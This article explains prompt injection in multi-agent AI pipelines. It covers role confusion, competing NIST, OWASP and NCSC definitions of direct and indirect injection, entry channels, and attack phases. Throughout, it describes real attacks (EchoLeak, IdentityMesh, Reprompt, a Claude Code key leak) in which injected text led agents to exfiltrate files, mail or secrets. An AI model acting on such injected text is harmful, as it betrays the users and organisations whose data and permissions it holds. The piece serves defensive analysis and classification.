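# Prompt injection in multi-stage AI agent pipelines: direct and indirect injection, and finding where control is lost

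## How agent pipelines work and why models obey text they were meant only to read

Prompt injection is an attack on software that contains a language model. Text that the model should only have read, or that comes from someone with no authority to instruct it, changes what the model does. For example, an assistant summarising a web page may act on a sentence that the page's author addressed to AI systems. When models only answered questions, the worst result was a bad answer. Many models now send mail, edit files and move money, and developers often chain several together. An injected sentence can therefore cause harm several steps later, in a part of the system that never processed the original page.

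### The parts of a pipeline

A language model only produces a continuation of the text it is given. All the text it is given at one time is its context. Ordinary software around the model controls what goes into the context and what happens to the output.

The developer's standing instructions, called the system prompt, usually come first in the context. They describe the application and how the model should behave in it. The user's request follows. In a plain chatbot, the software then shows the model's reply to the user and waits. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes an agent as software that repeatedly prompts a model, acts on each output and puts the result into the next prompt. This cycle is the agent loop. The agent acts through tools, such as a web browser,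 a code interpreter or a mail client. The model only writes a request that names the tool and its inputs. The software carries out the request and adds the tool's output to the context as more text. The loop ends when the model writes an answer instead of another request.

Other components also add text to the context. With retrieval, the software searches a document collection or the web for passages relevant to the request and pastes them in. A session is one bounded run of an agent, after which the software discards the conversation. Memory is a store that outlasts the session, so a later run can read what an earlier one wrote. An agent can also hand part of a job to a sub-agent, which has its own system prompt, tools and context and reports back in text. A pipeline is a workflow that joins such components, and each component, such as the step that reads a web page or the step that sends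 a message, is a stage.

A company might use a small pipeline of two agents to produce a regular email about its competitors. Agent A reads a web page and writes a summary to a shared memory. Agent B later reads the memory and emails a report. A has no access to the mail tool, and B never opens a web page.

| Step | New text in the context | Who wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A reads the page | The web page | A stranger |
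| Agent A writes to memory | The summary | Agent A, working from the stranger's text |
| Agent B reads the memory | The stored summary | Agent A, as far as the memory shows |
| Agent B sends the email | The report and the request to the mail tool | Agent B, working from the summary |

By the third step, Agent B's context holds a note from another part of the same system. Unless the memory records where its entries came from, nothing shows Agent B that the note's content came from a stranger.

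### One sequence of text

The email in this example can go wrong even when every component works as its developer intended, because the software joins the system prompt, the request, the web page and the stored notes into a single sequence of tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes. Markers label each part with a role, such as system, user or tool output, and developers train models to give some roles more weight than others. These labels help, but they "do not create a hard security boundary", according to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026). A role label only changes what the model is likely to write next, whereas an operating system can refuse a program access to a file whatever the program contains.

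Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, studied how four open models represent role labels internally. They wrapped neutral passages of web text in each of five role markers and trained a simple classifier (a probe) to identify the marker from the model's internal activations. Because the passages were identical in every condition, the probe could learn only the trace that the marker leaves. The researchers then took messages that real users had written to chatbots and labelled them as tool output. The probe still put the probability of user text at 76 to 88 per cent, depending on the model, and the probability of tool output never passed 20 per cent. The way a text sounds affects the same internal feature as the label, and has a stronger effect on it.

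The probe's reading for "user" also tracked the agent's behaviour. In 1,000 further runs, an agent had to summarise a web page that contained an injected command to send out a secret file. The command stayed the same while the text around it varied. The agent sent the file in 2 per cent of runs where the reading was lowest and 70 per cent where it was highest. The link held when Ye and colleagues controlled for the kind of framing around the command, so a few persuasive framings are less likely to explain it. They tested models with 20 to 120 billion parameters and left larger ones to future work.

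Developers can't simply train models to ignore every instruction outside the user's message, because agents need some of those instructions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, the University of California San Diego, NVIDIA and elsewhere, points out that users give agents loosely specified tasks and expect them to fill in the rest from what they find. Tool descriptions and add-on skills consist largely of instructions. When a user tells an agent to "do what the client's email asks", the requests in that email become legitimate instructions. So the model has to decide from the text, each time, which instructions in its context carry authority.

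Could better training make that decision perfectly reliable? Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, proved that it cannot, for models that process trusted and untrusted text together with no enforced separation. Their argument starts from how a model represents text. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and the word "send" gets the same vector whether the developer or a stranger wrote it. Suppose an ideal observer must guess from such a representation whether its source was trusted, with both equally likely beforehand. The lowest error rate the observer can reach is

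P = ½ (1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two sets of representations lie: 0 if they are distributed identically, 1 if they do not overlap at all. At a distance of 0.9 the observer still errs 5 per cent of the time, and only complete separation brings the error to zero. The second step is that untrusted text enters the calculation behind the model's decisions. A model computes each new internal state as a weighted sum over the earlier positions in the sequence, the stranger's included, and the choice to call a tool comes out of those states. Finally, the same content has endlessly many encodings, and no finite amount of training can certify that the model will treat them all alike.

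The theorem is fairly narrow. The overlap is obvious for single tokens, but Pant and colleagues assume it for states deeper in the model, where context has already changed how each word is represented. The probe results make that assumption reasonable. The property they prove unattainable is also modest. It requires decisions such as tool calls to depend on what untrusted text means and not on how it is encoded, so even a model that obeyed every injected instruction, in any encoding, would satisfy it. The proof also doesn't measure how often a given model fails. It does show that a guarantee would have to come from a design that enforces separation, for instance by having a program outside the model decide whether to permit a tool call. The theorem does not apply to such designs.

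### Early history

In September 2022, Riley Goodside showed that GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading model, would drop a translation task and follow a command contained in the text it was translating. The next day, *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) proposed the name "prompt injection". The phrase had already appeared on Twitter that May, the same month Jonathan Cefalu of the company Preamble reported the flaw to OpenAI. In November, *Ignore Previous Prompt* (Perez and Ribeiro, 2022) studied two versions of the attack on GPT-3: goal hijacking, which diverts the model from its task, and prompt leaking, which makes it reveal its instructions. Simple handwritten inputs were enough for both. In these cases, now called direct injection, the attacker was the user. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) showed that an attacker could instead plant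 instructions in content that a model would later retrieve. This indirect injection worked against real products, including Microsoft's Bing Chat. The paper also described a possible attack, close to the two-agent example above, in which the model in one application writes an injection into a memory that other applications share.

### The comparison with SQL injection

Willison chose the name because the attack resembles SQL injection, one of the best-known flaws in web software. Programs use the SQL language to give commands to databases. If a program builds a command by pasting a visitor's input into a string of SQL, the database executes any SQL in the input. Parameterised queries prevent this. The program first sends the command with a blank where the input belongs, and the database works out the command's structure before the input goes into the blank. The database then handles the input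 as a value, whatever it contains.

In NIST's March 2025 taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues still compare prompt injection to SQL injection. They write that language models do not receive data and instructions through separate channels, "a similar flaw" to the one behind SQL injection. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), considers the comparison dangerous in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the NCSC published in December 2025. A database engine carries out instructions and stores or uses data, so a defence can enforce a difference that already exists. A language model has no such difference to enforce because it only predicts the next token. If a recruiter's system asks a model to score a CV that contains hidden text telling it to approve the candidate, the model processes both the request and the hidden text as input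 for predicting the next token. Prompt injection may therefore never have a cure equivalent to parameterised queries, which prevent SQL injection.

NIST and the NCSC disagree less than the NCSC's title suggests. NIST is right that the two problems share a cause, since in both cases a developer joins trusted and untrusted text in one channel and relies on the receiving end to keep them apart. The NCSC's argument is about the fix, and Vassilev and colleagues don't promise one either. They suggest that designers assume injection is possible wherever a model receives untrusted input. David C worries that readers who know web security will accept the comparison and expect the same fix to work.

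Willison himself hoped for this in the 2022 post, which wished for an interface that would accept instructions and data as separate parameters. Four days later, in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022), Willison admitted to knowing how to beat SQL injection but having no reliable remedy for prompt injection. An April 2023 update to the first post called separate parameters "extremely difficult, if not impossible" with then-current models. According to Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, the obstacle is that SQL has a grammar that lets a parser identify exactly where a command ends and a value begins, while English has nothing comparable to separate an order from a report of an order.

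Researchers have tried to build the missing distinction between instructions and data into the model. *StruQ* (2024) borrowed the database remedy: a front end puts the prompt and the data into separate parts of a "structured query", and training teaches the model to follow only the prompt. It resisted a wide range of handwritten attacks, but Narisetty and colleagues report that Jia and colleagues later optimised attacks against it and reached a success rate of about 100 per cent on one benchmark. *ASIDE* (2025) rotates the vectors of all tokens that the deployer has labelled as data, so that the model represents the same word differently in an instruction and in a document. In tests of different angles on one model, a rotation of 90 degrees worked best, but the separation was still partial, with a score of 71.4 per cent.

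These attempts and the probe results suggest that the NCSC's claim of "no distinction" is slightly too strong. Models do form some representation of who is speaking, but an outsider can imitate a trusted speaker, so this representation provides little more security than having no distinction at all.

### The confused deputy

David C instead compares prompt injection to an older problem called the confused deputy, in which a component uses its privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. The name comes from Hardy's 1988 essay *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The operators had given a compiler permission to write files in a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. The compiler also let each user name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory.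 The user had no permission to write there, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records. Hardy explains that the compiler "serves two masters": it drew authority from both the operators and the user, and could not specify whose authority it was using for a particular file.

Agent B is in a similar position to Hardy's compiler. It is allowed to send mail in the company's name, and its context mixes the words of the developer, the user and, through agent A, a stranger. When it calls the mail tool, the request doesn't show whose words prompted it. Hardy's preferred fix for the compiler was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and grants the right to write to it, so that the compiler writes the user's output on the user's own authority. This works because a programmer can find the line of code that writes the output and tie it to the right token. No such line exists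 for a model's decision to send an email, which is why David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises developers to plan for the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools.

Permissions granted for good reasons cause trouble here, as they did at Tymshare. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* examines eleven attacks. In one of them, instructions hidden in a code file led Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to read secret keys and leak them through a network command. Anthropic required the user's approval for many such commands, but had mistakenly let this one run without it.

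The NCSC post also passes on a rule from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. Agent A reads a stranger's page, so under this rule it should have no more power than a stranger. The rule is harder to apply to agent B, which reads only the company's own memory. Whether B's privileges should drop depends on where the summary came from, which B may have no way to determine.

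After the loss of the billing file, Hardy asked "Who is to blame?" and found it hard to answer. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when its programmers wrote it, and became wrong only when the operators gave the compiler its extra permission. To discover that, someone would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file. If agent B in a pipeline sends a harmful email, there are at least as many possible causes. Agent A read a stranger's page and may have copied an instruction from it into its summary. The memory stored the summary without recording its origin. Agent B treated the stored note as an order, and the mail tool sent what B asked it to send. Each stage may have behaved as its developer specified, which makes it hard to say which one failed.

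## What separates direct from indirect injection

Security guides usually classify prompt injections by whether the attacker reached the model directly, as its user, or indirectly, through content the model takes in. That division suited applications with one model and one chat window, but it fits agent B badly because B works only from what agent A has written. The standard definitions conflict on how to classify cases like this.

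### NIST's definitions

Vassilev and colleagues base NIST's definitions on what the attacker can do. Query access is the ability to query a model and receive its outputs. Resource control is the ability to change something outside the model, such as a document or web page, that the model takes in at runtime. A direct prompting attack is "an attack conducted by the primary user of the system through query access". An indirect prompt injection is "executed through resource control rather than through user-provided input". A third party carries it out, often harming the primary user.

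The term "direct prompting attack" covers more than prompt injection. In the same glossary, prompt injection means exploiting software that joins untrusted input to a prompt from someone with more authority, such as the application's designer. In a direct prompt injection, the user's text follows the developer's instructions in the context and overrides them. Someone who queries a model with no system prompt can still attack it directly, but this isn't prompt injection because there is no higher-trust prompt to inject anything into.

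The definitions associate the primary user with query access and third parties with control of resources, but attackers can combine these differently. Someone who steals a password has query access without being the primary user. A dishonest primary user might control a resource by editing a shared document that the system later retrieves. Under the glossary's definition, that edit is an indirect injection, yet Vassilev and colleagues write elsewhere in the taxonomy that the primary user does not mount indirect attacks.

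### OWASP's definitions

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit foundation that publishes ranked lists of software risks, which auditors and corporate buyers often treat as a baseline. It released its current list for applications built on language models, OWASP (2026), on 3 August 2026. According to Respan (2026), a company that sells security tests for agents, the new edition defines an injection as direct when a user, or someone with the user's access path, supplies the input, and as indirect when the model takes in content from an external source that the user neither wrote nor saw.

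The previous edition, OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, more simply classed an injection as direct if a user's prompt changed the model's behaviour in unintended ways, and indirect if the input came from external sources such as websites or files. Either kind could be accidental. The 2026 edition still defines prompt injection by its effect, as input that makes the model behave in ways the developer did not intend, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) notes that the input may come from a legitimate user or a malicious one. NIST's glossary calls prompt injection an attack, so an innocent question that derails a chatbot can be a direct injection under OWASP's definition but not an injection under NIST's.

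The new wording settles the stolen password case, since the thief has the user's access path, but it creates another gap. Suppose a user reads an entire email, including the injected text, and asks an assistant to deal with it. The injection is not direct, because the user did not supply the text. Read literally, the wording also means it is not indirect, because the user saw the text. OWASP is unlikely to want to exclude such an ordinary case. "Neither wrote nor saw" probably describes the typical indirect injection, in which the user does not know the text exists, but it works less well as a test of whether an injection is indirect.

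### The dispute over jailbreaking

Jailbreaking means getting a model to break the restrictions on its output, for example by producing dangerous advice it would normally refuse to give. According to SC Media, OWASP's 2023 description of prompt injection tied it closely to jailbreaks. The 2025 edition separated direct from indirect injection more clearly but still described jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. According to Respan, the 2026 edition treats jailbreaking as a subset of direct injection.

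Willison rejects the classification of jailbreaking as direct prompt injection. He linked to the January 2024 edition of the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, which classified it that way, and commented that they had misclassified jailbreaking.

The definitions in NIST's 2025 edition support Willison's point. Injection requires text from two parties with unequal authority in the same context. A jailbreak requires only a restriction to bypass, which may come from the model's training, so a user can jailbreak a model that has no developer prompt. Injection can also happen without a jailbreak. For example, a stranger's web page might get an agent to forward a confidential email. If forwarding email is part of the agent's job, this breaks no rule about what the agent may produce, so training it to refuse dangerous requests would do little to prevent it.

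*The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (McHugh, 2026) proposes a scheme for recording attacks that distinguishes two failures. "Alignment bypass" defeats a model's refusal training or the constraints in its system prompt. "Capability abuse" steers how an agent uses permissions it already holds. A record can show either, both or neither.

NIST's 2025 edition mostly addresses the objection. It lists jailbreaks alongside direct prompt injections as kinds of direct prompting attack, so a jailbreak no longer has to be an injection. But the separation is incomplete. Vassilev and colleagues define every jailbreak as a direct attack, which makes the primary user the attacker, yet they list jailbreaking among the techniques third parties use in indirect injection. They also describe safety training and other defences against jailbreaks as protection from "direct prompt injection". It would be cleaner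 to define a jailbreak by the restriction it defeats, regardless of how it is delivered, since both a user's message and a third party's document can carry one.

### Author, channel and authority

Much of this confusion comes from conflating three criteria, namely author, channel and authority. The author is whoever wrote the text. The channel is the type of input that brought the text into the model's context, such as a user message, a retrieved document or a tool result. Authority is what the author is entitled to decide in this system.

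NIST distinguishes direct from indirect injection mainly by who wrote the injected text and what access that person had. The Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man uses the channel. An injection is direct if the attacker types it into the chat or input field, and indirect if it sits inside content that someone asks the model to read. OWASP's 2026 wording combines author and channel with what the user knew. All three approaches classify the standard examples the same way. A dishonest customer who types into a shop's chatbot is a user, writes in the user's channel and has a customer's authority. Someone who writes a hostile web page is a stranger whose text arrives through a tool result and who has no authority over the system.

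Authority is the hardest of the three to pin down, because it depends on the subject as well as the person. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) write in *MemHarmBench*, a benchmark for agents that keep memories between sessions: "Authority to supply information does not confer authority to set *rules*." In their example, an expense record names one company as the recipient of a reimbursement. A note that the agent imports from outside tells it to name a different company in future summaries. The note's writer might be a good source of facts about the expense, but had no authority to change who gets paid.

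A user can also give outside text more authority than they realise. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the user explicitly asks the agent to adopt a workflow convention, and the attacker's rule arrives as part of that convention. The user has authorised the agent to adopt a convention, but not to follow the attacker's rule.

Direct and indirect injection usually break different limits. A dishonest customer who injects directly has the authority to ask about an order or request a refund, and exceeds it, while a stranger who injects indirectly has no authority at all. The harder cases do not follow this pattern.

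| Case | Author | Channel | Author's authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user pastes in a stranger's text | The stranger | User message | None, unless the user grants some |
| A junior colleague instructs an agent in a shared workspace | The colleague | User message | Some tasks, but no standing rules |
| The software loads a tool description or skill file | The tool's supplier | Instructions that come with the tool | How to use the tool |
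| Agent A's output reaches agent B as a request | Agent A, working from a stranger's text | User message | A may assign B work; the stranger has none |

In the pasted-text case, a user copies a forum post into the chat and asks for a summary, without noticing that the post contains an instruction to AI systems. Under the Isle of Man's definition this is indirect, because the instruction sits in content that the user asked the model to read. Under OWASP's current wording it is direct, because the user supplied the input, and arguably also indirect, because the user neither wrote nor saw the instruction. Neither label fits under NIST's glossary. The attack isn't direct, because the primary user is not the attacker, and the glossary's definition of indirect injection excludes user-provided input. Elsewhere, Vassilev and colleagues describe indirect attacks more broadly, as depending on changes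 to external sources that end up in the context "even if not provided directly by the primary system user", which suggests that the user may sometimes provide them.

When a user unknowingly submits a stranger's injected instructions, the attack is better classified by who wrote them than by the channel they came through. Calling it direct would lead investigators to suspect the user, who is a victim. The channel still matters for defence because the software will label the stranger's words as the user's, so a filter that checks only tool results and retrieved documents will never examine them.

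In one of OWASP's 2025 scenarios, a company puts an instruction in a job description to identify applications written with AI. An applicant who doesn't know about the instruction uses a model to improve a CV and sets off the detection. OWASP calls this an unintentional injection, but that label depends on whose view one takes. The applicant didn't intend it, but the company planted the instruction on purpose, although many people would not call the company an attacker.

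The junior colleague's message looks like a direct injection by both author and channel, since the colleague is a user of the workspace and writes to the agent as one. But NIST's definition refers to the *primary* user, and a shared workspace may not have one. The person harmed is also likely to be someone else, such as the project's owner, which in NIST's account is typical of indirect attacks. The message is an injection only because the colleague lacks the authority to give the instruction, and neither label captures that. If the finance manager had sent the same instruction about payments, it would have been an ordinary request, and a system that gives every user message the same weight can't tell the two apart.

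Tool descriptions and skill files, the add-on instructions that teach an agent a procedure, raise a different problem because the developer wants the model to follow them. They don't count as injections merely because the model treats outside text as instructions. Under NIST's definition, a hostile tool description is an indirect injection if the attacker controls an external resource that the model consumes. Under OWASP's, it is indirect if the user never looked at the file. But whoever installed the tool gave its supplier limited authority to explain how the tool works, and an instruction to copy unrelated files to the supplier exceeds that authority. Such an instruction resembles a hostile update to ordinary software at least as much as it resembles a hostile web page. OWASP's list has a separate entry for supply-chain risks, which by Respan's account covers where a tool came from, so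 the same file could reasonably be classified as either an indirect injection or a supply-chain risk.

### One event with two labels

The last case in the table is the earlier example of the company that produces an email about its competitors, but without the shared memory. Agent A sends its summary straight to agent B, and the software puts the summary in B's context as a user message, because B's developer built B to take requests from users. A stranger's web page contains an instruction, A's summary repeats it, and B acts on it.

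This is a clear indirect injection for the pipeline as a whole, because the attacker controls a web page and the company's staff neither wrote the instruction nor saw it. But it looks direct if we consider only agent B. B's user is whoever sends it requests, in this case agent A, and the instruction arrived through the same channel as every legitimate request.

The stranger has gained control over what agent A sends, and with it A's ability to query B, much like a thief with a stolen password. That control is the reply to a possible objection that A isn't an attacker, since A has no hostile purpose and NIST's definition requires the primary user to conduct the attack. OWASP's phrase "someone with the user's access path" describes the stranger's position quite well, although OWASP may not have had agents in mind.

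The same injection can correctly be called indirect for a pipeline and direct for one of its agents. McHugh treats delivery as a relation between text and a system. It describes how content crossed a trust boundary, which is "not the same as whether the bytes sit in a chat message". Content in a pipeline crosses several boundaries, so the label is incomplete unless it specifies which one. The reverse case occurs when a malicious user gives agent A an instruction, A saves it in a file, and agent B later reads the file with a tool. That injection is direct for the pipeline and indirect for B.

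The instruction entered A's context in a web page, as tool output, which deserves little trust. It then entered B's context as a user message, which carries more weight. Passing through A raised the instruction's trust level, although nobody decided that it should. When the teams investigate afterwards, those responsible for B will see a harmful request from B's regular user, while those responsible for the whole pipeline can look for the web page it came from.

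Classifying by the outermost boundary would work within one company, and it would give the stranger's instruction a single label. It fails when the agents belong to different organisations, because no single operator is responsible for a boundary around all of them. If a travel agency's agent books rooms through a hotel's agent, the hotel has good reason to treat the agency's agent as a customer, and it cannot see which pages that agent has read.

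OWASP splits its guidance into two lists near this point. Respan explains that the list for language-model applications covers the model as a component of an application, and the list for agents covers the risk once the model has tools and memory and can affect other systems. OWASP advises people to read both, since many incidents fall on the boundary between them.

### Whether the distinction is worth keeping

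The distinction is worth keeping mainly because it identifies what access the attacker has, and therefore who can act against the attack. A direct attacker has an account or at least a connection, so Vassilev and colleagues suggest that operators log user activity, ban malicious users, verify identities and limit the number of queries. These measures do little against indirect injection, because the account in the logs belongs to the victim. For indirect injection, Vassilev and colleagues list other measures, such as filtering instructions out of third-party data, marking untrusted text, and using several models with different permissions.

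The two kinds of attacker can also gain different things. A customer who injects instructions into a shop's chatbot gains only the permissions that the chatbot has and the customer lacks. A stranger who reaches a user's personal assistant may gain every permission the user has given it, including access to mail and files that the stranger could not otherwise open. Indirect injection can also take less effort. One hostile resource can affect every system that takes it in, as McHugh points out, whereas a direct attacker has to address each system separately.

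The distinction also matters for responsibility. A dishonest customer who injects instructions directly has abused a service, but the owner of an assistant hijacked through indirect injection has probably done nothing wrong. Attention should then turn to the stranger who planted the instructions and to whoever connected the assistant to untrusted content without adequate limits. Lawyers, insurers and the victim all need to know which kind of injection occurred, so an incident report should include it.

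For agents, however, two categories are too few. "Indirect" groups a stranger's web page with a tool description that the developer installed and a message from another agent, though these sources have very different authority. In *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that classifying injections by path alone is insufficient for agents that keep information between sessions, because both direct and indirect injections can either end with the session or outlive it. Their scheme has three sources: input that users control, external content, and resources that reach the agent through tools. They separately record where the influence persists, how it gets back into a context, and what the attacker wants.

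McHugh keeps the division between direct and indirect injection but makes it one entry among several, with separate entries for persistence and for the channel, which may be another agent. This helps with cases such as a hostile instruction in a configuration file that a programming agent reads when it starts work. McHugh classes the instruction as usually indirect, and occasionally direct, when someone writes it, and separately records its persistence, which matters when the agent reads the file later.

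This is a sensible place to draw the distinction. If the boundary is clear, the distinction gives a reasonable first account of how an attacker got in, but it is a poor guide to what happened next. The attack on the two-agent pipeline was indirect, but that label doesn't show whether A should have left the instruction out of its summary, the software should have marked the summary as untrusted, or B should have refused the request.

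### What benchmarks mean by "direct"

Published benchmarks don't use the word "direct" consistently, which makes their results hard to compare. MemHarmBench has 96 direct cases and 192 indirect ones. In the direct cases, Wang and colleagues change the instruction that the agent receives and attribute it to a collaborator with few privileges. In the indirect cases, they leave the harmless instruction alone and add an external item that carries the attack. Their direct attacker is therefore the junior colleague from the table. NIST's direct attacker is the primary user, who may have far more authority, and a model could well treat the two differently.

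Xie and colleagues define direct injection as injection that originates in instructions a user provides. In each of their benchmark's 486 cases, the agent first receives an adversarial request. The researchers then end the session, discard the conversation and start a new session of the same agent with a clean request from the victim. The attacker acts as the user in the first session. In the second, the victim is the user and the attacker's influence comes from stored material, so an analyst who examined only that session could reasonably call the injection indirect.

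Other benchmarks avoid the word by testing only one kind of attack. AgentDojo, as Vassilev and colleagues describe it, measures prompt injection through data that external tools return, so it uses "prompt injection" to mean the indirect kind. A good score on AgentDojo is no evidence that an agent can resist a dishonest user, or that agent B can resist a request from a compromised agent A.

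## Where injected text can enter a pipeline

Outside text can reach a model through at least seven channels: the user's request, configuration and skill files, tool descriptions, retrieved documents, tool results, memory, and messages from other agents. These channels differ in who can write to them and in how much of the pipeline the text can influence. A developer who wants to protect a pipeline, or work out what went wrong in one, therefore needs to consider the channel as well as whether an injection is direct or indirect.

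### The entry channels

A run starts with the user's request, which sets the task, so anything in it can affect every later step. The user may not have written all of the request, even if they pasted nothing in. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 36 published attacks and studies, includes an attack on Microsoft Copilot in which the injected text arrived in a link's address, and one on the workspace app Notion in which it arrived in an uploaded document.

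Configuration and skill files usually load before the work begins. A programming agent may read a file of project rules from the code repository every time it starts. Anyone who can change the repository can change those rules, which then apply to everything the agent does in the session. Skill files similarly give the agent instructions for a particular procedure. In one case in the survey, from January 2026, an injection that began with a skill file led Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent for office tasks, to leak the user's files.

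Tool descriptions also enter the context early, because the model needs each tool's name, purpose and inputs before it can choose one. The tool's supplier usually writes them. Many agents receive these descriptions over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. All the descriptions share one context, so a hostile description can change how the model uses other tools, even if the model never calls the tool described. Brodt and colleagues list an attack from April 2025 in which a malicious MCP server obtained users' conversations.

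To inject text through retrieved documents, an attacker has to get it into the collection, and the search then has to select it. Getting text in can be easy because many collections include material from outsiders. In an attack on Salesforce's Agentforce, the text came in through a website form for sales enquiries and led the agent to leak customer records. The search component only passes on passages, so the harm depends on the model that receives them. That model may give its user a wrong answer or, if it has tools, act on the injected text.

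Tool results are the broadest channel. They include web pages, emails, calendar entries, source code and error messages. They arrive during a task, just before the model chooses its next action, which can use any tool it has. In 8 of the 36 surveyed cases, a web page was the only entry point for injected text.

A single tool result can contain text from several people. An inbox search, for example, returns emails from different senders. *METAPI* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit that turns ordinary tests of agents' abilities into tests of injection, therefore divides each result into segments with one owner each and checks whether that owner has a role in the task. If a user asks an agent to pay a bill, the biller is a participant and may decide the amount, but the sender of an unrelated email in the same inbox is a bystander and may not. A new amount is ordinary data if it comes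 from the bill and an injection if it comes from the other email. Marking the whole inbox as untrusted wouldn't distinguish the bill, which the agent needs, from the unrelated email. Participants can also exceed their authority. Job candidates may describe their own qualifications in a CV, for example, but may not declare that the personnel department has already approved the hire.

Memory and messages from other agents carry text that is already inside the system, because an earlier run saved it or another agent read it. Brodt and colleagues do not list either as the initial entry point in any of their 36 cases. For a pipeline as a whole, these are mostly places where injected text re-enters a context. But in the two-agent example, injected text can reach agent B, which has the mail tool, only through the shared memory. McHugh counts messages between agents, tool descriptions and tool outputs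 among the least monitored channels. Any of the seven entry points can also carry images or audio, which a text-only filter will miss.

### Three attacks on real products

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that became public in June 2025, let an attacker extract confidential information by sending an employee an email. Copilot answers questions by searching a user's mail and files. When the employee asked an unrelated question, the search could return the attacker's email together with confidential documents, and the model would then write confidential information into a part of its answer that triggered an automatic web request. The request carried the information out without the employee having to click on anything. According to McHugh, Microsoft's own servers forwarded the request to the attacker, and Copilot used only access it already had. The security company Aim Security calls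 this kind of failure an "LLM Scope Violation".

In EchoLeak, the injected text entered through a retrieved document, and the harm occurred when software displayed the answer. Many developers would not think of the display stage as able to act. A review of only the model's tool calls could have missed the leak, because the data left the system through the answer itself.

An attack called IdentityMesh, from August 2025, injected text through a tool result instead. The agent in Perplexity's Comet browser read an issue (a public discussion thread about a piece of software) on the code-sharing site GitHub. Injected text in the issue led the agent to the user's Gmail account and then to post private email content as a public comment on GitHub. The harm occurred at this last step, which appeared on GitHub's side as a logged-in user writing a comment.

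Reprompt, the link attack on Microsoft Copilot, used two channels within one session. The link brought in the initial text. Copilot then repeatedly fetched new instructions from a server the attacker controlled, so the attacker could change what Copilot looked for while it kept leaking data. An investigator who found the fetched instruction behind a leak would have the immediate cause but not the entry point, which was the link.

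Researchers built all three attacks to demonstrate a weakness, so they knew the entry point from the start, whereas the victim of a real attack has to work it out afterward.

### Stages and attack phases

A stage is a component of the pipeline, while an attack phase describes how far the attack has progressed. The four phases are exposure, when the injected text enters a model's context; storage, when a component saves it; relay, when one agent passes the text or its meaning to another; and execution, when a model takes the action the attacker wanted.

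Several phases can take place at one stage. For example, an agent can use its mail component to read a hostile email (exposure), forward the injected text to a colleague's agent (relay), and send out a secret file (execution). One phase can also take place at different stages. Storage, for instance, can happen in a memory, a mailbox, a calendar or a code repository. An incident report therefore needs to give both the stage where the attack happened, such as the mail component, and the phase it reached, such as relay.

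Brodt and colleagues propose a longer list of phases, which they confusingly call stages. They borrow the term "kill chain" from network security, where it means the steps an intruder takes from first access to final goal. They argue that prompt injections have come to resemble malware and call them "promptware".

| Phase in the Promptware model | What happens | Closest of the four phases |
|---|---|---|
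| Initial access | Injected text enters a model's context | Exposure |
| Privilege escalation | The text gets the model past its restrictions, as in a jailbreak | None |
| Reconnaissance | The model, following the text, finds out what data and tools it can reach | None |
| Persistence | The text survives in a memory or document for later use | Storage |
| Command and control | The agent keeps fetching new instructions from the attacker | Repeated exposure |
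| Lateral movement | The attack spreads to other agents, applications or users | Relay |
| Actions on objective | The agent leaks data, spends money or does other harm | Execution |

A phase model is useful mainly because it draws attention to what happens after entry. Brodt and colleagues assign defences to each phase, such as asking the user before the agent writes to long-term memory, or checking whether an outgoing message repeats text from an incoming one. Developers who think of injection as bad input will put all their defences at the input. The model also separates kinds of partial failure. If agent A reads an injected instruction and ignores it, the attack ends at exposure. If A copies the instruction into the shared memory and B ignores it, no harm has occurred yet, but the hostile text is still in the company's memory.

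In the survey, later attacks covered more phases. None of the 3 cases from 2023 covered four or more of the seven phases, compared with 7 of the 12 from 2024 and 15 of the 21 from 2025 and January 2026. No case covered more than five. Lateral movement appeared in none of the 2023 cases and in 8 of the 21 most recent. But Brodt and colleagues selected prominent cases, many of them demonstrations, so the trend may partly reflect what researchers found interesting enough to build. Products also gained more tools and memory over the same period, which would give any attack more available phases.

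The count also depends on how they classify each case. They count EchoLeak as a four-phase attack. One phase is persistence, because the email stayed in the mailbox until a search retrieved it. Another is privilege escalation, but McHugh classes EchoLeak as mainly capability abuse, which has no refusal to overcome. Without those two phases, EchoLeak has only the two that nearly any successful injection has.

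The comparison with malware fits worst for privilege escalation. Malware gains rights that the operating system had denied it, whereas Brodt and colleagues define a model's privilege as its willingness to use abilities that its training or system prompt restricts. But an injection doesn't always need a jailbreak, and they accept that initial access may be enough when the injected text contains a request the model would carry out anyway.

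Malware also behaves fairly predictably once it runs, whereas a model may or may not follow a given piece of text. Storing text in an assistant's long-term memory therefore guarantees only that the text will be in the context again. Brodt and colleagues write that it "guarantees" the text's reactivation, even though their comparison table lists this difference between malware and models.

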